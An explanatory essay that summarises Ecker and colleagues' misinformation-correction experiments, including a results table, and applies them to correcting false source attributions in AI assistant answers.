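A correction given soon after a false claim can undo most of its effect. In their first experiment, Ecker and colleagues had 292 Americans read invented news articles. In one, a researcher claimed that a blood-pressure drug also relieved menopause symptoms. Some versions added a correction from a gynaecologist, some revealed that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, and some did both. About a minute after finishing the articles, participants answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim, such as whether health insurance should cover the drug.

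| What the article contained | Reliance on the claim, 0–10 | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 | |
| False claim only | 6.87 | 0% |
| False claim, source discredited | 5.17 | 62% |
| False claim, corrected | 4.62 | 82% |
| False claim, corrected and source discredited | 4.17 | 98% |

The last column shows each reduction as a share of the 2.76 points that the false claim had added. The influence a false claim still has after a correction is called the continued influence effect. It may occur because people don't connect the correction with what they learned earlier, or because they later recall the claim without the correction.

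Corrections of AI answers would rarely work this well. Ecker and colleagues put their corrections in the same article as the claim, while someone who reads a false attribution in an AI answer might see a correction days later or never. If a correction removes 82% of the effect for readers who see it, but only one in ten do, it removes about 8% of the total effect. Quote-level grounding would prevent about six times as much if it stopped even half of false attributions. Companies know which users received the wrong answer, so they could reach more of them by placing corrections in their saved conversations.

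A false attribution also needs two corrections, one about the source and one about the claim. Readers should learn that the statistics office never reported that rent control reduced building, and what is known about whether it did. If the correction covers only the source, readers should ideally believe the claim as much as they would have if the office had never been named. Ecker and colleagues corrected claims rather than attributions, so it is unclear how close readers would come to this ideal.

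Discrediting the source makes little sense here, even though it removed 62% of the effect by itself. The statement about the researcher worked because it gave people good reason to distrust her. The statistics office has done nothing wrong. Persuading readers to distrust it would reduce belief in both the invented finding and the accurate figures it publishes every month, and would add to any damage the error has already done to its reputation.

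It is fairer to discredit the assistant than the office it wrongly cited. In a second experiment with 564 people, Ecker and colleagues told some participants that a source had a history of misleading claims. This removed about 70% of the effect when the source was a person and 58% when it was an invented media outlet. They suggest that people hold outlets to a lower standard because outlets publish so much, and people may treat AI assistants the same way. A general warning about an assistant's record would also make readers doubt its correct attributions, which are the large majority. A correction that blames the assistant for one specific error, and quotes what the office actually published, avoids most of that doubt.
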